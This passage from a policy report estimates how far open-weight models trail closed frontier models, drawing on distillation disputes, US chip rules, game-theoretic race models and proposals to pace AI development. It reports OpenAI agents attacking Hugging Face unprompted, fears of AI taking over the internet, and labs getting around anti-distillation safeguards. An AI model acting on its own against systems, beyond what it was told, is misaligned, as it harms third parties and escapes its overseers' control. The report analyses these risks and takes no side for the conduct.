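where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to match GPT-4 after its release, it was about 21 months behind the date on which OpenAI had the model, minus however long DeepSeek held its own model back.

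The delay between training a closed model and releasing it can be longer than the measured lag. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests used by Cloutier and colleagues, and Moonshot had promised its weights by 27 July, a lag of 48 days. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic might have finished training the underlying model, Mythos, in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Counted from then, the lag would be up to 162 days.

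Including unreleased models can also widen the gap. In CAISI's tests of how well models write working attacks on a web browser's code, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model, scored 41. Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, scored 57, so including it almost doubles the gap. It makes little difference on the private programming test, where Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5.

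There is no general way to correct for the delay between training and release, because companies rarely publish the dates on which they finish training. The delay also appears to vary a good deal, and was shorter for Mythos than for GPT-4. But it almost always lengthens the lag, because the open developers who matter most publish soon after they finish training, or at least have commercial reasons to. Secrecy would extend a joint project's lead by however long the project held its models back.

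### Cost at the same capability

Measuring the lag by scores alone also leaves out the cost of reaching them. If an open model can do the same work as an older closed one at a fraction of the price, a user with a fixed budget can run it more times and keep the best answer. The open model may then be closer to the frontier in practice than single scores indicate.

The savings from using an open model depend on which closed model it is compared with. UK AISI compared costs at list prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, its rough equal on short cyber exercises, cost $0.28. In the second pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Both Claude models were expensive flagships. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap closed model of similar capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper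 on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent higher.

Closed developers also offer last year's capability at a low price, and open models are only modestly cheaper than small closed ones. Running a model repeatedly helps only on tasks it can sometimes solve. The lower cost of open models therefore narrows their lag much more on routine work than on the hardest problems.

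### From a measured lag to a project's lead

The lags come from a period when closed developers raced one another and sold access to most of their best models. A joint project would change both conditions. The measurements show how large a gap outside developers would have to close and how quickly they have closed similar gaps before, but not how much these changes would slow them.

If the project began with the average gap of early 2026, eight points on the ECI, and then halted, its lead would last roughly seven months to a year, judging by the scores in Epoch AI's table. The best open model's score rose from 133.1 at the end of 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) to 151.6 in April 2026 (Kimi K2.6). That is about 14 points a year, the same pace as the frontier, and at that pace outsiders would catch up in almost seven months. But most of the rise came early. An open Qwen model had already reached 145.8 in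 July 2025, and from then on the pace was less than eight points a year, at which catching up would take a full year. Both estimates are longer than the headline lag of four months, but too short to allow a pause of several years.

The best estimate for a project to plan with depends on what it is trying to protect. If it is protecting revenue, the relevant measures are general public tests and price, where open models are closest to closed ones. If it is protecting safety, the relevant measure is the lag in the specific dangerous capability, which for cyber attacks is longer than the general average. No public benchmark covers the unreleased models that matter to rival states.

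All of these averages also leave out every capability that open models have yet to match, because a lag can be measured only once an open model has caught up. In the joint British and American test, the best closed models achieved full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 attempts, and Kimi K3 in none. Nobody knew in July how long that gap would last. A project that made a similar jump might keep its lead for much longer than the average, or lose it with the next open release.

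## Evidence on what the lag depends on: copying, computing power and published methods

A halt by the joint project would slow outside developers only to the extent that their progress depends on work at the frontier. They advance through cheaper training, distillation, access to chips, and research and staff from other laboratories. A halt would affect each of these differently.

### Cheaper training

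Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers reach a given capability with less computation each year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that this lets more developers afford a given capability (the access effect) and gives every developer a better model for the same budget (the performance effect). The developers with the largest budgets can therefore stay ahead while older capabilities spread. A project that stopped training would no longer get better models from its budget, while outside developers would continue to benefit from both effects.

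The time an outsider with a fixed budget must wait before it can match a frontier model is

t = ln r / ln k

where t is in years, r is the number of times more computation the frontier model took than the outsider can afford, and k is the factor by which the computation needed for that capability falls each year. With a tenfold handicap and a requirement that falls by two thirds a year (k = 3), the outsider waits 25 months. The requirement would have to fall by a factor of between 30 and 100 every year to produce the lag of six to eight months seen in early 2026.

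Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a tenfold disadvantage in computing power is realistic for some developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. However, that spending also covers experiments and serving customers, and outsiders' budgets grow too. Suppose a frontier model took only three times as much computation as an outsider has, the outsider's computation triples every year, and the computation needed to match that model falls by two thirds every year. The outsider would then catch up with the model in six months without copying anything, so a short lag does not prove that outsiders depend on the frontier.

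Actual cases of catching up are hard to attribute to algorithms alone. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1, released only months earlier, took ten times as many. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked, and many small models are trained on the outputs of larger ones. Both comparisons therefore probably overstate how much computing power an isolated developer could save.

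### Published research and staff movement

AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a developer that already knows which methods work can get by with much less. It may learn this from a paper, a new employee, or just the news that a competitor has succeeded. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Within months of o1's release, several companies also built reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Cloutier and colleagues describe a recurring cycle in which one frontier laboratory jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer the advance until they catch up.

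Epoch AI doubts that this can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the frontier would have advanced by then. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying ideas leaves them a lot to work out. Ideas and people also move towards the frontier. Closed developers can read the papers that open developers publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

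A secretive joint project would publish less and lose fewer staff to outsiders, but outsiders would still learn from one another. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American institute Ai2, notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that many Chinese laboratories build on their peers' innovations, which lets new methods spread quickly among them. He thinks this makes China the most likely place for a discovery that would put open models ahead. He considers such a discovery possible but expects open models to stay six to nine months behind.

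### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training on them, is cheaper than having a new model find good answers by trial and error. But it depends on frontier developers to build the stronger model first.

Epoch AI's evidence on how much distillation saves is patchy. When DeepSeek's R1 was the teacher for smaller Qwen models, the savings in computation ranged from several-fold on a set of science questions to more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. This range suggests that the savings depend heavily on the test. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold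 but probably cannot close it.

The student model also has to be large enough to acquire the teacher's abilities. R1, the teacher, scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. After distillation, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do worse outside the areas their training data covered, which would fit the longer lags on private tests.

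Anthropic published its figures on distillation on 10 September 2026, accusing seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges for four of them. The last column of the table converts these counts into tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, assuming that each exchange yields 1,000 tokens.

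| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Tokens, at 1,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 151 billion |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 23 billion |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 12 billion |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July | 3.4 billion |

Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. On these assumptions, even Z.ai collected nearly that much. But the counts do not measure how much any model improved. Anthropic says, for instance, that Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies, so part of the traffic served customers directly.

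Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its figures. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, reported that Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba earlier in the summer involved almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, but the September report attributes Alibaba's campaign to more than 3,500. The two figures may cover different activity.

Other evidence supports the general claim that Chinese developers distil American models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency had named six Chinese companies two days before Anthropic did, and said the practice went back to 2024. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers,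 patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. This evidence comes largely from Chinese sources, so it does not depend on Anthropic's ability to identify who is behind an account.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, The Business Times reports. Most of K3's improvement over earlier Kimi models could have come from the new architecture even if Anthropic's counts are accurate and K3 learned some of its skills from Claude. A better architecture improves what a model learns in pretraining, the long and expensive first stage that gives it its basic abilities. Distillation mostly helps in post-training, which refines how the model handles particular tasks.

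Lambert thinks distillation probably accounts for a large part of open developers' ability to keep up, but expects it to matter less over time. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Training on a stronger model's answers cannot fully replace that experience. Outsiders would then rely less on frontier models but need more computing power of their own.

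### Restrictions on copying and chips in autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI improved their defences against distillation, and the United States government restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad. Together, these changes test how much outside developers depend on frontier models and on American chips.

Closed developers look for and block accounts that use their models to collect training data. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA. Anthropic guarded its newest model more closely than its older ones. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, found the defences too hard to get past and turned to Opus 4.6. The defences did not stop the copying, but they left Z.ai to copy an older model, released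 four months before Fable 5.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced the chip rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Chinese developers had been able to train models on advanced American chips in foreign data centres without importing any. The rule's text also states a more direct aim, which is to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

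According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. Data centres that share work as a single system count together towards this threshold.

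The Vanguard USA (2026) puts the threshold for needing a licence at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese company without a licence could therefore still rent enough chips to train a model on the scale of early 2025 in about five months. It would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for a global ban in less than six weeks.

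Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to comply. VOA reports that the bureau, in guidance issued on 1 December, told some of these operators that they needed a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue and that it would consider requests case by case. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad stresses in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that operators must hold the licence by that date, not just have applied for it. The firm also finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's covered customers combined. If it applies separately, several Chinese developers could each rent just under 750 chips in the same data centre.

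The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside export controls, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

### Reported effects and forecasts

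Most of what outsiders know about the effects comes from Reuters' unnamed sources in The Business Times.

| Subject | Reported by early December 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Planned for November but not out by 26 November; one source partly blames safeguards against distillation | First quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot's major releases | Six months apart since July 2025; safeguards have slowed development | 12 months or more apart if it loses all overseas computing power; Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027 |
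| Overseas chips | Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information | Depends on which operators receive licences by 17 February |

The chip rule is unlikely to have caused the initial delay to GLM-5.5, because the model was due in the same month the rule took effect. The safeguards are a better explanation, but the model's size may also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's GLM-5.4. Training a much larger model can take longer than planned. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have made up some of the lost time through its own research.

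Moonshot has partly worked around the safeguards. One of the Reuters sources said the company began distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. In November, four months after K3, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put only 93 days behind the frontier. The safeguards may have slowed Moonshot, but they had not produced a visible gap by then.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner than chip restrictions, because they hinder post-training for intermediate releases. He expects the chip restrictions to have a major effect on pretraining for new flagship models. A strong intermediate release from Moonshot is therefore evidence that the measures against distillation have not had a large effect so far, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the chip restrictions.

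Differences between companies could help to separate the effects of the chip rule and the safeguards in 2027. If Moonshot and Alibaba, which rent more computing power abroad, fall behind while Z.ai and DeepSeek keep pace, the chip rule is the more likely cause. If all four fall behind while the best closed models keep improving, the safeguards become a stronger explanation. Either result would be difficult to interpret if the Chinese chips proved unreliable.

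### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

Some critics of export controls expect the controls to fail because they give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argued that Huawei's chips were already "quickly filling the gap". That summer Huawei showed a cluster of 384 chips that analysts said outperformed one of Nvidia's leading systems on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. The Nvidia system has 72 chips, so Huawei compensated for weaker chips by using more of them, which works if enough chips and electricity are available.

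More than a year later, supply still appears to be the problem. The Reuters source familiar with Moonshot's operations said computing capacity in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. It is also looking for more capacity in Europe, but the American rule applies there too.

Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen at first, but thinks the switch could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A joint project that relied on controlling chips might therefore gain a few years and then lose some of its influence.

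Chip shortages can also encourage developers to publish their weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained in 2025 that a company without enough chips to serve its customers can release the model and let hosting services abroad run it. Tighter controls could slow the floor's rise while giving Chinese developers another reason to keep publishing weights.

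### A project that sells little or no access

If a joint project did not give outside developers access to its models, they could not distil those models or use them in research to help them catch up. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for research, including developing training infrastructure and studying model architectures. Epoch AI expects the use of AI in AI research to matter much more within a few years.

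There is good evidence that preventing distillation would slow outsiders, since milder restrictions already appear to have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. The size of the effect is much less certain. Suppose distillation lets an outsider reach a given capability with a third of the computation it would otherwise need. Without distillation, cheaper training and additional chips would have to make up that factor of three. This would take a year if training costs fell by two thirds annually and the outsider's chip supply stayed fixed, or six months if it also tripled its computing power each year. The project would gain this time only once, and after that the outsider would advance at its own pace. The factor of three is a guess within Epoch AI's "several-fold" range, so the delay could easily be half or twice as long.

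The project would gain this time only if outsiders had no other strong model to learn from. Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta suggests that a project containing Anthropic and OpenAI would achieve little by withholding its models while Google sold access to a comparable one. A project of middle powers would achieve even less, because the American companies would keep selling access to their models. Even if the project included every leading closed developer, outsiders would still have the answers they had already collected. Outsiders could also keep learning from one another's published models, though this would mainly help weaker developers catch up with the best open one.

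As reinforcement learning becomes more important, secrecy will probably protect the project less and control over chips will matter more. A project led by the United States could use both, at least until Chinese chips improve. But it would have to guard access to its models closely. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba involved almost three million exchanges a day. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, less than two days at that rate would produce as much text as the distillation of R1 required. Even a short period of poorly guarded public access could therefore undo much of the benefit of secrecy.

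## Formal models of a race with an outside follower

A delay of a few months helps a joint project only if the project can use it to slow down, and whether it can depends on how the leader and its followers react to each other. Researchers have modelled such races mathematically, but none of the models below includes a follower that gives its product away.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable one by skipping precautions.

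A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

The version closest to a race with open-weight models is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

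s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of Δ and enmity of e, the leader can adopt a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), its AI works 40 per cent of the time with a lead of 0.4 and 20 per cent of the time with a lead of 0.2. At enmity of 0.5, these figures rise to 80 and 40 per cent. In this model, a rising floor would shrink a joint project's lead and so lower the level of safety it could adopt.

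The number of teams and what they know about each other also affect the risk. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this example because a team that knows its rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners. Publishing a model's weights gives rivals this kind of knowledge. But when enmity is low and a little corner-cutting greatly improves a team's position, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

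Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and mention joint projects as a way to reduce enmity. If four of the five teams in the bottom row merged, two would remain and the risk would fall from 67 to 42 per cent. If those two also halved their enmity, the risk would fall to 23 per cent. A joint project would therefore help even with one developer outside, but much of the danger would remain. Fewer teams are generally safer, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

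The race in this model happens once, and capabilities never change. A leader cannot pause to test its system, and a follower cannot learn from the leader. Only the winner's AI matters in the model, whereas a published AI model that comes second can still do harm. The assumption that the first AI decides everything also makes losing very bad for a developer. A developer that could regain the lead a few months after losing it would have less reason to take risks.

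### When a rival is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race that unfolds over time. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology, and in every period each has the same fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the third level can no longer cause a disaster. Below that level, its most capable version is riskier than a version one step weaker. A disaster lowers both states' utility by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's utility by e, and winning leaves it unchanged.

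The paper compares the case where both states are at the second level with the case where one is still at the first. A state at the first level that wants to deploy anything has to deploy the best it has. Once it reaches the second level, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one worked example, the risk per attempt falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent when the state catches up.

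Whether the lagging state deploys a risky technology depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its less advanced technology will settle the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. If this product is at most twice the lower of the two risks, neither state deploys anything until the technology is safe. With a lower risk of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.02, so two states with enmity of 0.2 would both wait if that chance were no more than 10 per cent. Somewhat above the limit, the laggard still waits while it is behind, but both states would deploy if they were level, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes this case, saying that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Above a higher threshold, the laggard deploys even while it is behind, and a gap becomes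 more dangerous than a tie.

A rising floor could raise or lower this risk. It could bring a hostile state level with the leader, which might make that state more careful. It could also move states and groups that had no hope of competing into the dangerous position of being capable but behind. A published model would probably do both, because everyone can download it. Stafford and colleagues consider a similar case, in which great powers can no longer keep technical secrets from one another. They suspect that additional competitors would increase the risk, and note that a state with a temporary advantage would be tempted to use it before it disappeared.

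Their paper also suggests that a project could increase the risk of disaster by sharing its safety research. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, the states never deploy their most capable versions while the risk from deployment is above about 20 per cent. If research reduces that risk to below about 17 per cent, they deploy those versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Safety methods that help only a little could therefore encourage outsiders to deploy systems they would otherwise not have used. This matters less at high enmity, since the states may already be using their riskiest systems.

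The model does not include imitation, because a laggard's chance of moving up a level does not depend on how far ahead the leader is. Research also continues at the same rate whatever the states decide. A state that waits delays deployment but keeps learning, so the results apply better to a project that delays using a new system than to one that stops training.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two falls within certain limits. Forethought's design relies on a broadly similar bargain, offering incentives to countries outside the project. Open-weight models would weaken this bargain because an outside government would give up less for knowledge if it could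 download much of the result, and because an agreement with one developer would not stop the others from publishing.

### Free copying and the incentive to invest

Capability comes from chance in both of these models, so neither explains how hard a leader works to stay ahead. Economists have studied that question for ordinary firms. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared patents with profit margins in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it and took low margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, forming an inverted U that peaked near the median industry. The shape remained when they used privatisations, merger rulings and the European single market to isolate changes in competition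 that innovation had not caused.

In Aghion and colleagues' explanation, each industry has two firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms compete away each other's profits, so each has a reason to get ahead, which grows stronger as competition increases. They call this the escape-competition effect. Fiercer competition discourages a firm that is behind from catching up, because it would earn little profit once level.

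The model also includes a copying rate, h, at which the firm behind catches up without spending anything. If π is the leader's profit and d is the strength of competition, from one half to 1, then each of two level firms chooses a research intensity of

n = √(h² + 2dπ) − h

Suppose π = 0.5 and d = 1, so that level firms earn nothing. Without free copying, each level firm's rate of innovation, n, is 1. When the rate of free copying, h, is 0.5, n falls to 0.62, because a lead is worth less if a rival will soon copy it. Total progress in the industry, counting copied steps as well as new ones, still rises from 0.69 to 0.86 steps per unit of time. This is because the firm behind catches up faster, so the two firms spend more of their time level, which is when they compete to get ahead.

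For a project that needs revenue, d = 1 resembles an open-weight model catching up with the project's own. The formula then supports part of the argument about a floor, because it implies that a developer that has lost its lead has a strong incentive to regain it. But easy copying weakens that incentive, so a floor that rises mainly through imitation would push the project less than one that rises through outsiders' own research.

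The model cannot show whether a floor forces a leader to keep doing research while it is ahead. Aghion and colleagues allow a maximum gap of one step and assume that if the leader takes another, the follower automatically learns the previous one. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none until its rival catches up. A real project could benefit from a larger lead. The follower in the model also has to profit from its product, so strong competition discourages it from doing research. A developer that publishes its weights to attract hosting customers, or because a government pays it to, might continue its research anyway.

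### A follower that publishes: a worked illustration

A simple calculation can combine imitation with a free follower. The calculation is original to this report, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to roughly match the benchmark data.

Let g be the project's lead over the best open-weight model in ECI points, and measure time in years. The project advances r points a year. The floor rises by a + k·g points a year, where a is the pace that outsiders manage on their own and k is the extra pace they gain from imitation for every point by which the project is ahead. A larger lead gives them more to copy. The gap then changes at the rate

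dg/dt = r − a − k·g

The starting gap is Epoch AI's eight-point average for early 2026, and the project starts at 15 points a year, roughly the frontier's recent pace. Suppose the gap is steady at first, so that dg/dt is zero. Then k has to equal (15 − a) / 8, and each assumption about the outsiders' own pace determines how much they gain from imitation:

- If a = 15, then k = 0, and outsiders need no help from the frontier.
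- If a = 5, then k = 1.25, and imitation supplies ten of their 15 points a year.
- If a = 0, then k = 1.875, and everything they achieve comes from imitation.

Now the project stops, so r = 0. With k = 0 the gap closes at 15 points a year and disappears after 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. When k is above zero, the equation has the solution

g(t) = (8 + a/k) · e^(−kt) − a/k

If a is also above zero, the gap reaches zero at t = ln(1 + 8k/a) / k. With a = 5 and k = 1.25, this is ln 3 / 1.25 = 0.88 years, or about 10.5 months. With a = 0 and k = 1.875, the solution is g = 8e^(−1.875t). Outsiders then never quite match the project's last model, but they halve the gap every ln 2 / 1.875 years, or about 4.4 months.

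If the project slows to 7.5 points a year instead of stopping, outsiders who need no help gain 7.5 points a year on it and catch up in 12.8 months. In the other two cases, the gap settles at (7.5 − a) / k, where dg/dt is again zero, so the project keeps a lead of two points when a = 5 and four points when a = 0.

| | Outsiders independent (a = 15, k = 0) | Mixed (a = 5, k = 1.25) | Outsiders only imitate (a = 0, k = 1.875) |
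|---|---|---|---|
| Project keeps its pace of 15 | Lead stays at 8 points | Lead stays at 8 points | Lead stays at 8 points |
| Project slows to 7.5 | Caught in 12.8 months | Lead shrinks towards 2 points | Lead shrinks towards 4 points |
| Project stops | Caught in 6.4 months | Caught in 10.5 months | Never caught; lead halves in 4.4 months |

Past measurements of the lag cannot settle the argument because, as the top row shows, the lag is the same in all three cases, whether outsiders progress on their own or by imitation.

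To hold a lead of L points, the project has to advance at a + k·L points a year. In the mixed case, that is 15 points a year for a lead of eight, ten for a lead of four, and five for no lead. With a floor, the project therefore has to advance only as fast as outsiders progress unaided, plus the extra speed needed to keep its required lead. If outsiders are fully independent, even the smallest lead requires 15 points a year. If they only imitate, the project can advance as slowly as it likes and still be slightly ahead. The mixed case is the most plausible, given that safeguards against distillation appear to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

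How much lead the project needs can matter more than which case is true. A project that could tolerate a tie could stop for between 6.4 months and forever, depending on the case. If it had to stay four points ahead, perhaps because it depended on sales, it could stop for only 3.2 months with independent outsiders, 3.9 months in the mixed case and 4.4 months with pure imitators. Secrecy would help somewhat, since halving k in the mixed case when the project stopped would increase the time outsiders needed to catch up from 10.5 months to 13.3.

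The calculation leaves out jumps at the frontier, changes in outsiders' chip supply, and the longer lags in fields such as cyber attacks. It also treats all outsiders as one developer with no reason to stop publishing.

### What short pauses can show

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in 2026, but only for weeks. In the illustration, a complete halt of four weeks reduces the project's lead by 1.15 points if outsiders are independent and by 1.07 points if they only imitate. This difference is far too small to measure, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 points. The three cases start to differ clearly after about six months, when the remaining lead would be 0.5, 2.4 or 3.1 points.

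A company can therefore pause for a few weeks without learning much about whether it could sustain a year-long pause. The 2026 pauses do show that leading developers will sometimes stop part of their work while rivals are close behind.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a longer slowdown for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outside evaluators confirm this, but not to halt training.

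Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that developers could gain this time without giving up the American lead.

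The illustration offers a rough test of that claim. Suppose the critical level is 15 points above the frontier. The leading developers would reach it in one year at full speed and two years at half speed. If outsiders mostly imitate, they stay behind throughout and the slowdown gains a year. If they are independent, they have 23 points to cover at 15 points a year and reach the critical level in 18.4 months. The slowdown would then gain only 6.4 months, and the first model at the critical level might be one that anyone could download.

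Amodei's position on foreign rivals fits this reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supported restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In the illustration, chip controls reduce a, and protection against theft and distillation reduces k. These measures would apply to Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights. They would also weaken Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them.

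In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought China was already so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. That is hard to reconcile with lags of three to eight months, unless most of the Chinese developers' progress depends on the frontier. He also reported that President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, so the leading companies were more willing to slow down together than the governments whose help they would need.

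In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged that a company that leads in order to set a good example speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence while the safety standards they copy remain inadequate. A joint project would have the same problem if outsiders learned from its models.

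## Market data on prices, usage and revenue

A joint project that slowed down would still have to pay for computers and staff, and free models could reduce any revenue it earned from sales. By the autumn of 2026, open-weight models accounted for most of the usage on two services that give developers access to AI models. Closed developers still collected most of the revenue there, and much more revenue than a year earlier.

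### How a capability loses its price

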